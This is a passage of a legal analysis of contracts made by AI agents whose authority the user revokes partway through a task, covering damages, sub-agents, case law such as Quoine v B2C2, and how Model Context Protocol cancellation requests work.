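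Section 2-708(2) requires "due credit" for the proceeds of resale, which would eliminate most claims of this kind if a court deducted the whole resale price. American courts generally do not make that deduction for a seller that would have made both sales. The seller still has to show that it could have supplied both customers and that the second sale would have been profitable.

A user can compare these figures with the cost of going through with the purchase. Someone who pays $2,000 for the lamps and resells them for $1,700 also loses $300, and has to find a buyer. If the seller has ample stock, going through with the purchase may well cost less than repudiating the contract.

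### Mitigation and the venue

The Uniform Commercial Code's sales rules do not cover the hire of a room, so damages for the venue come from common law. If the 10:11 booking binds the user, perhaps because a court treats the software as a tool, the venue can claim what performance would have brought it, minus what it saves. It cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, a limit called mitigation.

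If the user cancels the $3,000 booking and the venue cannot find another client despite reasonable efforts, the venue saves $400 on staff and cleaning, so its loss is $2,600. If it lets the room to another client for $2,200, it still has to pay for staff and cleaning, so its loss is $3,000 − $2,200 = $800. Spending $50 to advertise the room would bring that claim to $850.

The venue cannot increase its claim by leaving the room empty. If it turns down a suitable client who would have paid $2,200, it can probably recover only $800. It need not take unreasonable steps, such as accepting a client who is likely to damage the room. But if it has a second free room that would have suited the new client equally well, the $2,200 does not reduce what the user owes. The venue would have earned that money anyway, so its loss is again $2,600.

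Mitigation gives the user a reason to act quickly, because the venue has no reason to look for another client until it learns that the user isn't coming. Telling the venue clearly a month before the event may cost the user a few hundred dollars, while waiting until the night before could cost $2,600. The caterer can also avoid most of its costs if it finds out before buying the food or hiring staff.

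The comments on section 2-610 apply a similar limit to sales of goods. A seller that waits beyond a commercially reasonable time for the buyer to perform cannot recover losses it should have avoided.

### "My agent was revoked"

If a user writes to the lamp seller, "I revoked my agent's authority this morning, so the order is void," the seller can treat the message as a repudiation because it shows that the user does not intend to pay. The order is not void, because the AI agent had actual authority at 10:01. The user's honest mistake about agency law probably does not help, because the test in the official comments is whether the user's action "reasonably indicates a rejection of the continuing obligation".

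The caterer's case is easier to get wrong, because the caterer accepted after the software had read the revocation. That contract also binds the user, so refusing to honour it would be a breach. The user could correctly refuse to honour the projector contract if the seller cannot show apparent authority. The user therefore needs to check when the AI agent made each commitment before writing to anyone.

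A more limited message carries little risk: "This agent no longer acts for me. Please send all questions about the order to me." It changes the contact person without refusing to perform. Asking for a discount is not a repudiation either. But under the comments, a demand is a repudiation if, on a fair reading, it means the buyer will perform only on conditions that go beyond the contract. "I'll take the lamps only if you knock off $300" would probably qualify.

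Even the limited message could worry a seller. Under section 2-609, a party with reasonable grounds to doubt the other's performance can demand adequate assurance. A party that fails to give it within 30 days of a justified demand repudiates the contract. If the seller sends that demand to an inbox that only the AI agent has been reading, the user could repudiate the contract without knowing it.

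Providers should also be careful with features that cancel everything when a user presses stop. Software that sends "order cancelled" to every supplier may validly cancel one contract but appear to repudiate another. The lamp seller, unaware that the AI agent has lost its authority, could try to hold the user to that message.

### Taking a repudiation back

Under section 2-611, the user can retract a repudiation until their next performance is due, unless the seller has already cancelled the contract, materially changed its position or otherwise shown that it considers the repudiation final. The user can retract by any method that makes clear that they intend to perform, but the retraction must include any assurance the seller has justifiably demanded.

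Suppose the user repudiates the lamp contract at 10:25 and discovers at 11:00 that the order was authorised. If payment is due on Friday and the seller has done nothing yet, the user can write, "Please disregard my earlier message. I will accept and pay for the lamps." This restores the contract, although the seller can claim an allowance for any delay the repudiation caused. If the seller resold the lamps at 10:40, it is too late to retract and the user owes damages.

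The user cannot assume that a silent seller is still waiting. According to the official comments, silence may leave the matter open but does not mislead the party that repudiated. The seller may generally pursue its remedies in good faith without warning the user, unless it has done something that makes a warning necessary. A user who wants the lamps after all should therefore retract the repudiation at once, and may have to pay the $2,000 early if the seller reasonably asks for that assurance.

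## Sub-agents and hired services in written law

In the launch example, nobody tells the second agent about the revocation, and at 10:20 it orders programmes for $800. Whether the user owes the printer anything depends on the second agent's legal status, whether the first agent was allowed to engage it, and whether the second agent's authority ended when the first agent's did.

### What the second agent might be

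Software developers use "agent" more loosely than lawyers do, so a "second agent" listed in a log may have no power to bind the user.

A sub-agent may be another process of the same AI agent, since software can split a task by starting a copy of itself for each part. A copy that the same provider runs is not a separate legal agent.

If another company runs the second agent, that company may be a sub-agent. Under section 3.15(1) of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an agent appoints a sub-agent to do work the agent has agreed to do for the principal, and is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. The sub-agent has two principals, the agent and the agent's own principal.

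The first agent may instead have chosen someone to act directly for the user. Section 194 of the Indian Contract Act (official text on India Code) covers an agent who has authority to name another person to act for the principal. In its first illustration, a client tells a solicitor to sell an estate by auction and to employ an auctioneer. The auctioneer the solicitor names is the client's agent, not a sub-agent.

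The difference affects who is responsible to the user if, for example, the second agent has the wrong date printed on every programme. If its operator is a sub-agent, section 192 makes the first agent's side responsible to the user. If its operator is the user's direct agent, section 195 requires only that the first agent chose the operator with ordinary prudence. In one illustration, a merchant buying a ship for a client hires a surveyor of good reputation, who carelessly picks an unseaworthy ship. The surveyor, not the merchant, is responsible to the client.

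Finally, the second agent may belong to an independent service that sells a result. A business that promises the programmes by Friday for a fixed price, and decides for itself where to print them, buys from the printer on its own account and has no power to bind the user.

To decide which of these a service is, it helps to ask whose instructions it follows, in whose name it places orders, and who has agreed to answer for its mistakes. The service's description of itself does not settle the question. Singapore Law Watch cites an English case, *Garnac Grain v Faure & Fairclough*, for the rule that people who have agreed to what the law regards as agency are principal and agent even if they say they are not.

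### Authority to appoint a sub-agent

Under section 3.15(2) of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. Users seldom give that permission explicitly, so it usually has to be inferred from the task, like the delivery driver's authority to buy fuel.

Courts and legislators have mostly asked whether the work calls for a sub-agent. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (1927) held that Fish & Schulkamp, an insurer's general agents for all of Wisconsin, had implied authority to appoint sub-agents because they were reasonably necessary for placing the insurer's business. Section 190 of the Indian Contract Act forbids an agent to delegate what it has undertaken to do personally, unless the custom of the trade allows a sub-agent or the nature of the agency requires one. Article 2.2.8 of the UNIDROIT Principles gives an agent implied authority to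 appoint a sub-agent for acts the agent could not reasonably be expected to perform itself.

These tests suit human agents, who cannot cover a whole state alone. They are harder for an AI agent to meet. Software that could order lamps from a shop at 10:01 could presumably have ordered programmes from a printer just as easily, so the user can argue that it did not need a sub-agent. The provider's best answer is custom, because if AI agents routinely pass parts of a task to more specialised ones, a user who chooses such a product may have accepted the practice. Clear terms of service would strengthen this argument.

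An AI agent may also have authority to hire someone without having authority to let them spend the user's money. Arranging an event involves hiring people, but a printer or florist does not need the power to bind the user. A user could therefore accept that the agent was free to buy programmes from an independent service, yet deny that it could appoint a sub-agent to place orders in the user's name.

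If the appointment was unauthorised, section 193 of the Indian Act treats the first agent as the second agent's principal. The first agent is responsible to both the user and the printer, and the user owes the printer nothing. Software cannot be held legally responsible, so the printer would have to persuade a court to hold the provider responsible instead.

### When a sub-agent's authority ends

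If the user's instructions did allow the AI agent to appoint a sub-agent, an old American rule would make the sub-agent's authority depend on the first agent's, because it came through that agent. According to Law Dictionary's *Revocation*, which cites Story's treatise on agency, revoking an agent's authority also revokes that of "any substitute he may have appointed". On this view, the sub-agent lost its authority by 10:12 at the latest, whether or not it knew of the revocation.

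The rule has exceptions. A ship's mate appointed by the master keeps his power if the master dies, presumably because somebody has to command the ship. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *By Operation of Law* (2016) also states that an agent's death ends the authority of its sub-agents, unless the principal expressly agreed that their appointments would continue. A user could consent in advance in the same way, for instance by telling the AI agent that the printing should go ahead whatever happens to the rest of the task.

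The alternative is that a sub-agent keeps its authority until it has notice of the revocation. The third Restatement has sixteen sections on how authority begins and ends, and none gives a separate rule for sub-agents. Sections of the second Restatement cannot simply fill the gap, because the American Law Institute's *Agency* describes that edition as "completely superseded". But the third Restatement's sections on agents in general suggest that authority lasts until the sub-agent has notice.

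Section 3.15(1) makes the sub-agent an agent of the user, so the usual rules on notice and reasonable belief apply to it. At 10:20 the second agent had heard nothing since its appointment at 10:07, so it had no reason to think the user had changed their mind. The first agent's knowledge does not change this, because the law imputes knowledge from agent to principal, not the reverse, and the first agent is one of the second agent's principals.

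The United States therefore has no single written rule on the point. On the reading that best fits the current Restatement, a sub-agent's actual authority ends when it has notice that the user has revoked that authority, or when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the user no longer wants the act done. The second condition, from section 3.09(2), could matter a good deal with software. If the second agent tried to report to the first at 10:18 and received the reply "this task has been cancelled", it should have concluded that the user no longer wanted programmes.

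The Montana Code Annotated leads to a similar result, since the company running the second agent had no notice at 10:20.

India's legislation combines the two approaches. Under section 210, when an agent's authority ends, so does the authority of all the sub-agents it appointed, "subject to the rules herein contained regarding the termination of an agent's authority". One of those rules is section 208, under which termination takes effect for an agent only when the agent knows of it. Read together, the two sections mean that a user who revokes the first agent's authority doesn't have to revoke the sub-agent's separately, but the sub-agent keeps its authority until it learns of the termination.

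The words in brackets in section 210 most naturally qualify the termination of the sub-agents' authority, because they come directly between "causes the termination" and "of the authority of all sub-agents". A user could instead read them as referring only to the first agent, so that the authority of all sub-agents ends as soon as the first agent knows of the revocation.

Revocation should probably take effect for each agent only when that agent receives notice of it. A company that runs a specialist printing agent cannot see the messages between the user and another company's software. If its authority ended without its knowledge, it could owe the printer compensation for claiming authority it no longer had. The drawback for the user is delay. In a chain of five agents that each take two minutes to pass on a revocation, the last would keep its authority for eight minutes after the first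 lost its own.

The case for the older rule is stronger when the first agent has ceased to exist. Under section 3.07(3) of the Restatement, a company's authority as an agent generally ends when the company does. If the provider closes, nobody may be left to pass on the news or to answer for what the sub-agent does, and a sub-agent that kept its authority would act without supervision.

### Who has to tell the second agent

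If the second agent's operator is a sub-agent, the user is one of its principals and can revoke its authority by writing to it directly. In practice the provider is much better placed to tell it to stop. The provider's software chose the second agent, has its address, read the revocation at 10:12 and could have passed it on in seconds. The provider cannot object that the revocation had already ended its own authority, because telling a sub-agent to stop creates no obligation for the user.

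The provider also has a legal reason to pass the message on, because it is responsible to the user for the sub-agent's conduct under both section 3.15(1) of the Restatement and section 192 of the Indian Act. If the user has to pay the printer because the provider didn't pass the message on, the user has a good claim against the provider for the $800. This again assumes that the provider, not its software, is the legal agent.

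The Texas Insurance Code's *Appointment of Subagent; Termination* (2019) requires an insurance agent to notify the state's insurance department when it appoints a sub-agent, and to report promptly if it ends the appointment for a reason other than the sub-agent's misconduct. The insurer need not appoint each sub-agent separately, but there is an official record of who they are. No comparable register exists for AI agents, though a provider could keep a list for each user of every agent its software has engaged.

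The user is worse off if the second agent's operator is the user's direct agent. Section 210 covers only sub-agents, and under section 194 such a person is not a sub-agent. Revoking the first agent's authority would therefore leave the second's intact, and the user would have to end it separately. Telling the AI agent "you no longer act for me" does not do that, though a message that the event is off might, but only once somebody had forwarded it.

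A user who does not know that the second agent exists cannot use that as a defence against a printer who dealt with it while it had actual authority. Permission to appoint a sub-agent can be implied, and nothing in section 3.15 requires the first agent to report whom it has appointed. The user could also end up with two sets of programmes if they order their own from another printer at 10:15. Section 207 of the Indian Act treats this kind of conduct as an implied revocation, as when an owner authorises someone to let a house and then lets it personally. But a revocation, whether implied or express, affects an agent only when the agent knows of it.

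Section 213 of the Indian Contract Act helps the user because it requires an agent to provide proper accounts on demand. When revoking an AI agent's authority, the user should ask the provider for the name of every person and service the software engaged and how much each may spend.

### The $800 programme order

The table shows what the user owes the printer under American agency law, assuming that the second agent ordered in the user's name wherever it had the power to. The table leaves out apparent authority.

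| What the second agent is | If its authority falls with the first agent's | If its authority lasts until it has notice |
|---|---|---|
| Another process of the same AI agent | Nothing | Nothing, because the software has already read the revocation |
| A sub-agent | Nothing | $800, with a claim against the provider |
| The user's direct agent | $800, unless the old rule on "substitutes" covers it | $800 |
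| An independent service | Nothing, because the printer's contract is with the service | Nothing, for the same reason |

If the second agent is part of the same software, the provider could argue that the process handling the printing had not read the message. That argument would be no better than a travel agency's claim that the clerk who took a cancellation never told the clerk at the next desk. The user would still risk a court treating the software as a tool and attributing the order to them.

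A printer who cannot show actual authority must rely on apparent authority, and has little evidence for it. The user has never dealt with the printer, and the second agent's own statement that it is ordering for the user does not count. An American decision that Syfert reproduces quotes Mechem's treatise on agency, which compares a claim to act for somebody else to a railway crossing, as a warning to "stop, look and listen". People who deal with a supposed agent must find out whether it has authority and how far that authority goes, and must prove both if the principal disputes them.

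The printer's case would be much stronger if the AI agent had written to it at 10:07, "This service will be ordering our programmes." The AI agent had actual authority to arrange the event at that time, so the message would arguably have been the user's own statement about the second agent. Singapore Law Watch describes a comparable case, *Kelly v Fraser*, in which the trustees of a staff pension plan had left it to a manager to tell members what had been approved. The manager accepted a transfer into the plan without the trustees' knowledge, but what he had told the member still bound them. Courts apply this exception cautiously, because otherwise agents could vouch for their own authority.

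If the second agent ordered without mentioning any customer, the printer could not have relied on an appearance of authority. Section 2.06(1) of the Restatement can still make an undisclosed principal liable, but only if the principal had notice of the agent's conduct, knew or should have known that others might act on it, and did not take reasonable steps to tell them the facts. A user who had never heard of the second agent did not have notice of its conduct.

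Some written laws protect the printer more fully. Section 208 of the Indian Act protects a printer who does not know of the revocation. The user would owe that printer the $800 even if the second agent's operator had read the revocation before ordering, provided the operator was a properly appointed sub-agent or a direct agent. The California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* (2010) protects people who deal with an agent in good faith and without actual knowledge that the principal has revoked its authority. In both India and California, the printer would first have to show that the second agent once had authority to act for the user. Article 2.2.10 of the UNIDROIT Principles could also help the printer.

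As Singapore Law Watch points out, apparent authority lets the third party sue the principal but does not let the principal sue the third party. A user who decides to hold the event after all, and wants the programmes at the agreed price, would therefore have to ratify an unauthorised order first.

The user owes a different amount if the service is independent. If the AI agent engaged it in the user's name at 10:07, while the agent still had authority, the contract binds the user just as the lamp order does. Suppose the service agreed to supply the programmes for $900 and would pay the printer $800. If the user cancels at 10:15, the service has not yet ordered anything and loses only its $100 profit. If the user cancels at 10:25 and the printer insists on full payment, the service saves nothing and can claim $900. If the printer instead releases the order for a $200 fee, the service saves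 $600 and can claim $300.

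## Court decisions on authority withdrawn midway

No well-known ruling involves a user who revoked an AI agent's authority partway through a task, although a very recent or unreported one may exist. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* lists as an open question whether an agent's click binds its user at all. Both sides in a dispute over the launch event would therefore have to argue from decisions about human agents, auctions and older trading software.

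### A betting agent who paid after the client backed out

*The law relating to betting, time-bargains and gaming*, an 1892 treatise by Stutfield and Cautley, gives the facts of *Read v Anderson*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1884. Anderson telegraphed Read, a professional betting agent, to back certain horses. Read placed the bets in his own name, as was customary. The race was due to start at two o'clock, and at 3:05 Read handed in a telegram reporting that the horses had lost. That evening Anderson repudiated the bets, saying that Read should have confirmed them before the race. Read paid the winners anyway and sued Anderson for the money.

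Under an Act of 1845, bets were void but not illegal, so the winners could not have sued Read. But if he had not paid, he could have lost his membership of Tattersall's subscription rooms, where he did business, and his right to enter and run horses.

Read won at trial. The judge, Hawkins, held that authority to place a bet includes authority to pay it if it loses, and found as a fact that Anderson had not revoked that authority. He added that Anderson could not have revoked it once Read had placed the bets, because Read would have faced serious penalties for not paying. As an alternative reason, he said that someone who employs an agent for a lawful act that will ordinarily expose the agent to obligations implicitly promises to cover them, even if no court would enforce those obligations.

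Two of the three appeal judges agreed that Anderson had to pay. One of them, Bowen, inferred a promise by Anderson not to withdraw the authority. Brett, the senior judge, dissented. He thought Anderson had revoked the authority, and he refused to infer any promise to protect Read's place in a trade the law disapproved of.

The judges disagreed about whether Anderson had revoked Read's authority at all, so the case is less clear on revocation than its reputation suggests. They did not doubt that Anderson could have stopped Read before Read placed the bets. *Betting and the Law*, an 1889 article in *The Spectator*, likewise explains that the authority became irrevocable only after the bets were placed.

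*Read v Anderson* is relevant to the least certain way of paying for the lamps, in which the AI agent buys in the user's name but with the provider's card. The Indian rule on partly exercised authority protects an agent who is liable for the price, but Read recovered his money even though he was not legally liable to anyone. Suppose the provider had not yet paid for the lamps at 10:10, and a marketplace would suspend it for abandoning an accepted order. The provider could cite *Read* to argue that it was still entitled to pay, and that the user must reimburse the $2,000.

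This argument faces two obstacles. Hawkins expressly left open what would happen if an agent bet in the client's name. Stutfield and Cautley point out that in nearly all the similar cases, the client knew what the agent stood to lose by not paying. Few users, by contrast, know what a marketplace would do to their provider for not paying.

The case would not help a provider that commits itself after receiving the revocation. If the provider had notice at 10:10 and its software then paid for the venue with the provider's card, the provider took on that risk after its authority had ended.

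Parliament ended the rule for bets in 1892 by barring agents from recovering betting payments from their clients. The statute covered only bets, so it did not affect the reasoning for ordinary purchases.

### A commission is not enough

Stutfield and Cautley preferred Hawkins's alternative reason, the implied promise to cover the agent's losses. They argued that an agent has an interest in making a bet as soon as the client asks for it, so if any interest made authority irrevocable, the client could never change their mind. The same objection would apply to a provider that earns a fee on every purchase.

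A modern English case shows how narrow the exception is. The Australian winemaker Angove's used an English company, D&D Wines, as its agent and distributor, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, *Bailey and another (Respondents) v Angove’s PTY Limited (Appellant)* (2016). After Angove's terminated the agreement, D&D's liquidators wanted to collect the price of wine D&D had sold for Angove's. They argued that D&D's authority to collect had survived because D&D needed it to recover its commission.

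The Court of Appeal accepted this argument, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. Fountain Court Chambers explain that authority is irrevocable only if the parties both agreed that it would be and the principal gave it to secure an interest. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* (2016) gives the same general rule as the Restatement, that a principal can revoke authority even if doing so breaches a contract.

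A provider therefore could not keep buying for the user merely because it earns 3 per cent on each completed order. A term in its conditions that "tasks cannot be stopped once started" would not be enough to preserve its authority either. Read had already exposed himself to penalties on his client's instructions, whereas D&D wanted a convenient way to collect its commission.

### A seller who withdraws before the user ratifies

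A third party may also want to get out of a deal that an AI agent made without authority. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), Lambert made an offer to a company, and someone accepted it in the company's name without authority. Lambert withdrew his offer before the company ratified the acceptance, but the English Court of Appeal held him to the contract.

*The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*, an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, calls the decision perhaps the most striking application of the fiction that ratification is equivalent to prior authority. If the company's ratification dated back to the acceptance, Lambert was already bound by a contract when he tried to withdraw his offer.

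Suppose the 10:11 venue booking lacked authority because the provider had already received the revocation. At 1 p.m. the venue writes that it no longer wants the booking, and at 3 p.m. the user ratifies it. Under *Bolton Partners*, the venue is bound to the booking at $3,000, provided the user ratified within a reasonable time. If the user had decided not to ratify, the venue could have held them to the booking only by showing apparent authority.

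Lord Justice Fry, who had been in the majority in *Read v Anderson*, later called *Bolton Partners* a "remarkable" case that raised "some difficulties, both practical and legal". One difficulty is that a stranger with no authority can take away an offeror's right to withdraw. Software makes this worse, because an AI agent that misses a revocation could accept quotes from ten venues in a minute. Each venue would then have to keep its room free while the user decided which booking, if any, to adopt.

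The best defence of the decision is that Lambert got the contract he had asked for. If he thought the acceptance was valid, he had no reason to expect he could still withdraw. A ruling in his favour would have let him escape a bargain because of a defect that had done him no harm.

Judges elsewhere have criticised the rule too. In a 1925 High Court of Australia case about an agreement to take shares, Justice Isaacs wrote in dissent that *Bolton Partners* "is not good law". The majority did not let the appellant raise the director's lack of authority for the first time on appeal. In England, *Dibbins v Dibbins* (1896) limits the rule by preventing ratification from extending an option's deadline.

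Under the American rule, by contrast, the venue's message at 1 p.m. would prevent the user from ratifying at 3 p.m. This rule seems better for AI agents because either side can walk away until the user ratifies, and neither can speculate at the other's expense for long. However, a venue could use the agent's lack of authority to back out and let the room to someone else for more money. An American user who wants to keep an unauthorised booking should therefore ratify it at once and tell the venue.

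### An owner who dismisses the auctioneer

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Zuhak v. Rose* (1953) concerns an owner who stopped his agent in the middle of a sale. Rose advertised a farm auction "without reserve", meaning the property goes to the highest bidder whatever the price. When Zuhak had the highest bid, $41,000, Rose and his lawyer broke up the auction and dismissed the auctioneer. Zuhak then offered $45,000 privately. Rose refused, and Zuhak sued for the land.

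The court held that Rose had offered to sell to the highest bidder, and that Zuhak had accepted by bidding. Only a higher bid could have displaced his. By stopping the auction, Rose "merely deprived himself of the chance" of a higher price.

Rose and the auctioneer had privately agreed that the price had to satisfy Rose, but Zuhak was entitled to rely on what Rose had announced. Rose also objected that Zuhak lacked the written record the law requires for a sale of land. The court replied that Rose had himself revoked the auctioneer's authority to provide one. The court later vacated its order by agreement between the parties, but its opinion still stands.

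The Georgia Court of Appeals (1986) held that the auction sale of a truck was final even though a seller tried to withdraw the truck after a bid. Under Georgia's statute, a seller can withdraw goods from an auction without reserve only if nobody bids within a reasonable time. The court also refused to let the sellers deny that their auctioneer had conducted the sale without reserve.

At an ordinary auction, by contrast, the seller can generally withdraw the goods until the hammer falls. Whether the seller is bound therefore depends on what bidders have already been promised, rather than on the dismissal of the agent who was running the sale.

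Suppose a user has an AI agent auction some spare chairs online. The listing says "no reserve", but the user has privately told the agent not to sell for less than $200. If the user shuts down the agent when the highest bid is $120, the bidder can cite *Zuhak* to claim the chairs for $120, even though the agent stopped running before it could send a confirmation. If the listing had not said "no reserve", the user could probably have withdrawn the chairs.

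The analogy is weaker if the user never saw the listing, because Rose knew how his sale had been advertised and added to the auctioneer's announcements in person. Such a user could argue that the software made the promise alone. The bidder would then have to show that the agent had actual or apparent authority to offer the chairs without reserve.

These cases are also consistent with *Antwine v. Reed*. The landowner there was not bound to sell because the buyer learned of the revocation in time, while Rose stopped his auctioneer only after Zuhak had acquired a right to the land.

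### Trades that two programs made

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns contracts that programs made with no human involved at the time. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own software did about 98 per cent of the market-making, which means placing standing orders to buy and sell so that others can trade. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the software to match. The software could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin.

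By 19 April few orders remained. The exchange's system wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

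B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for about 3,092.5 bitcoin in 13 trades. The ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the going rate. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them.

### Why the reversal was a breach

Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it. Quoine argued that this bound only its customers, but the court found nothing in the wording that exempted the exchange. The court also refused to imply a term allowing Quoine to reverse abnormal trades, because it would have contradicted the express term.

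Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website the month before, which warned that it might cancel a trade based on an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that their terms had changed. Even if it had been, it would have covered only prices that differed from what the customer had intended because of a system failure, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price that its programmer had chosen.

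This reasoning would apply to a marketplace that reverses a completed purchase at the user's request. Suppose the lamp seller's contract with a marketplace makes accepted orders final. If the marketplace cancels the $2,000 order at 10:15 because the user has revoked the AI agent's authority, it risks a claim by the seller. To offer an "undo" button, a marketplace needs a contract term that allows such cancellations, and sellers need to have had notice of that term.

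The court also rejected a suggestion that Quoine must have been its customers' agent. It compared the exchange to a messaging application, whose operator is not a party to contracts that users make through it. An AI provider might use the same comparison to argue that it is not its users' legal agent. But Quoine's exchange only matched orders that others had placed, whereas an AI agent chooses what to buy and from whom, so its provider does more than carry messages.

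### Whose knowledge counted

Quoine's main defence was mistake. If one side knows that the other is mistaken about a basic term, there is no contract. A Singapore court can also set a contract aside if one side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The two customers had believed they would trade at close to market prices. It was hard to decide what B2C2 knew, because nobody there was aware of the trades as they took place.

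The majority considered what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, knew. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. The trial judge had found that Boonen added the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm from unexpected events. Boonen learned of the fault at Quoine only after the trades. The mistake defence therefore failed. The majority also considered that the customers had in any case been mistaken about how the exchange would work rather than about a term of the contracts.

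The majority considered both what Boonen knew when he wrote the program and what he learned later, up to the time of the contract. It reasoned that a person running a program may learn of the other side's mistake after writing it and leave it running to take advantage.

This extension could help a user whose revocation has reached the other side. Suppose the venue's manager learns at 10:10 that the user has called off the event, but leaves the venue's booking software running so that it will receive the AI agent's acceptance. The venue could not rely on the fact that its software had no record of the revocation. In the launch example, however, only the user and perhaps the provider knew of the revocation, and the court's test depends on what the party seeking to enforce the contract knew.

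The majority's reasoning depended on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A court could therefore work back from a trade to the programmer's intentions. An AI agent can respond differently to the same request, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop for machines that could be said to have minds of their own.

An AI agent also has no obvious equivalent of Boonen. Its user usually has not programmed anything, and the people who built the model and the product have never heard of the venue. A court could consider what the user knew when instructing the agent, but *Quoine* does not require this.

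One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine set the trades aside. He thought the court should ask what a person would have concluded on learning of the actual circumstances. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which suggests that a person would have concluded something had gone wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he did not think that people who use them accept the risk of such obvious errors. It also mattered to him that nobody was relying on the rights of an innocent third party.

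Mance's approach would help most when a purchase is obviously absurd. If a faulty agent ordered 2,000 lamps for a room that holds 80 people, a seller who knew the size of the room would see that something had gone wrong. The venue booking looks ordinary, so even his approach would do little to help the user.

### Recent rulings on AI systems

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information about bereavement fares that its website's chatbot gave a customer.

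On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeal court, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about a shopping agent (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon at the user's direction. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

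The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the assistant as a tool, "however advanced". Perplexity's servers analysed screenshots and returned instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It therefore lifted an order that had barred the assistant from the store.

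The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court was only assessing Amazon's likelihood of success at a preliminary stage. Ropes & Gray point out that the court might have reached a different result if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly. The court also stated that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". In addition, the platform had refused permission in that case, while the user still wanted the assistant to act.

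### The venue's case and the user's

The venue could use *Amazon v. Perplexity* to argue that the AI agent was a tool, so the acceptance at 10:11 was the user's own act. It could also cite *Quoine* for the point that people who choose to contract through programs are bound even if they don't know about a particular contract. An English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed supports this point, because it bound insurers to policies that a program had issued for them without their knowledge.

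The user would reply that Perplexity's assistant was acting at its user's direction, but this user had withdrawn that direction a minute before the booking. The customers in *Quoine* had never tried to stop their trades. They had also used a platform whose terms made completed trades irreversible, and nothing in the launch example shows that the user accepted such a term before 10:11.

The user has a reasonable argument for distinguishing those cases, but it does not overcome the venue's lack of notice. The court in *Zuhak* also looked at what the owner had announced to bidders, not what he had arranged privately with his agent. The user's better argument is still that the provider was the legal agent and had notice before its software booked the room.

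Many of these disputes may never produce a ruling on agency law. Goodwin expects consumers who regret a purchase to argue that the agent exceeded its authority, but notes that large merchants can shift this risk to the payment platform by contract. A large venue with such a contract could recover its $3,000 from the platform without suing the user. Smaller merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power to get such a contract.

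## What agent and payment systems say about stopping a task

Many of these disputes arise because pressing "stop" does not reliably prevent the agent's next step. The button usually sends a cancellation request, and technical specifications set out how the receiving software should respond. These specifications are good evidence of what a user can count on, although individual products may do more or less than they require.

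### Cancelling a request to a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, such as a venue's booking system. The application that runs the agent is the client, and the tool's software is the server. To cancel a request, the client sends a notification containing the request's ID and, optionally, a reason. Over a web connection, the client instead closes the channel where it was waiting for a response, and the server must treat this as a cancellation.

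Under the *Cancellation* rules in the 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server that receives a cancellation "should" stop processing the request, free the resources involved and send no response. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement. The server may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it.

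Suppose the AI agent in the launch example accepts the venue's quote through such a tool at 10:11, and the client sends a cancellation at 10:12. The venue's server has probably recorded the booking by then, so it may ignore the cancellation. Under the rules, the client should also ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled. Ignoring a late response makes sense for a weather query, but the response to a booking may contain the only confirmation number. A client that discards it could leave the user with a $3,000 booking and no record of it.

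The venue also learns little about the agent's authority from a cancellation. MCP recommends that clients cancel requests that take too long, so without a stated reason the venue's server cannot distinguish a revocation from a timeout. The specification's example gives the reason "User requested cancellation". If the venue receives that message before recording the booking, it has some reason to know that the user does not want the room. But the message concerns only one request, so the venue could reasonably assume that the agent still had authority for everything else.

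Even a server that follows the recommendation may not be able to stop the work. MCP's toolkit for building servers in the Ruby programming language does not forcibly terminate a tool's code, according to its documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*. It gives the tool a signal to check while it works. A tool can stop early if it checks the signal between steps. If it never checks, it runs to the end and the server withholds its response. The client therefore receives no response whether the tool stopped before booking the room or booked it and finished.

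### What an acknowledgement proves

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for longer jobs. The server replies with a task ID, and the client checks the task's status at intervals (every five seconds in the document's examples). The status can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled.

When the client asks to cancel a task, the server must acknowledge the request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status may still be "working" after the acknowledgement and may later change to "completed". The acknowledgement therefore proves only that the server received the request, though that could help a user whose provider later denies having had notice.

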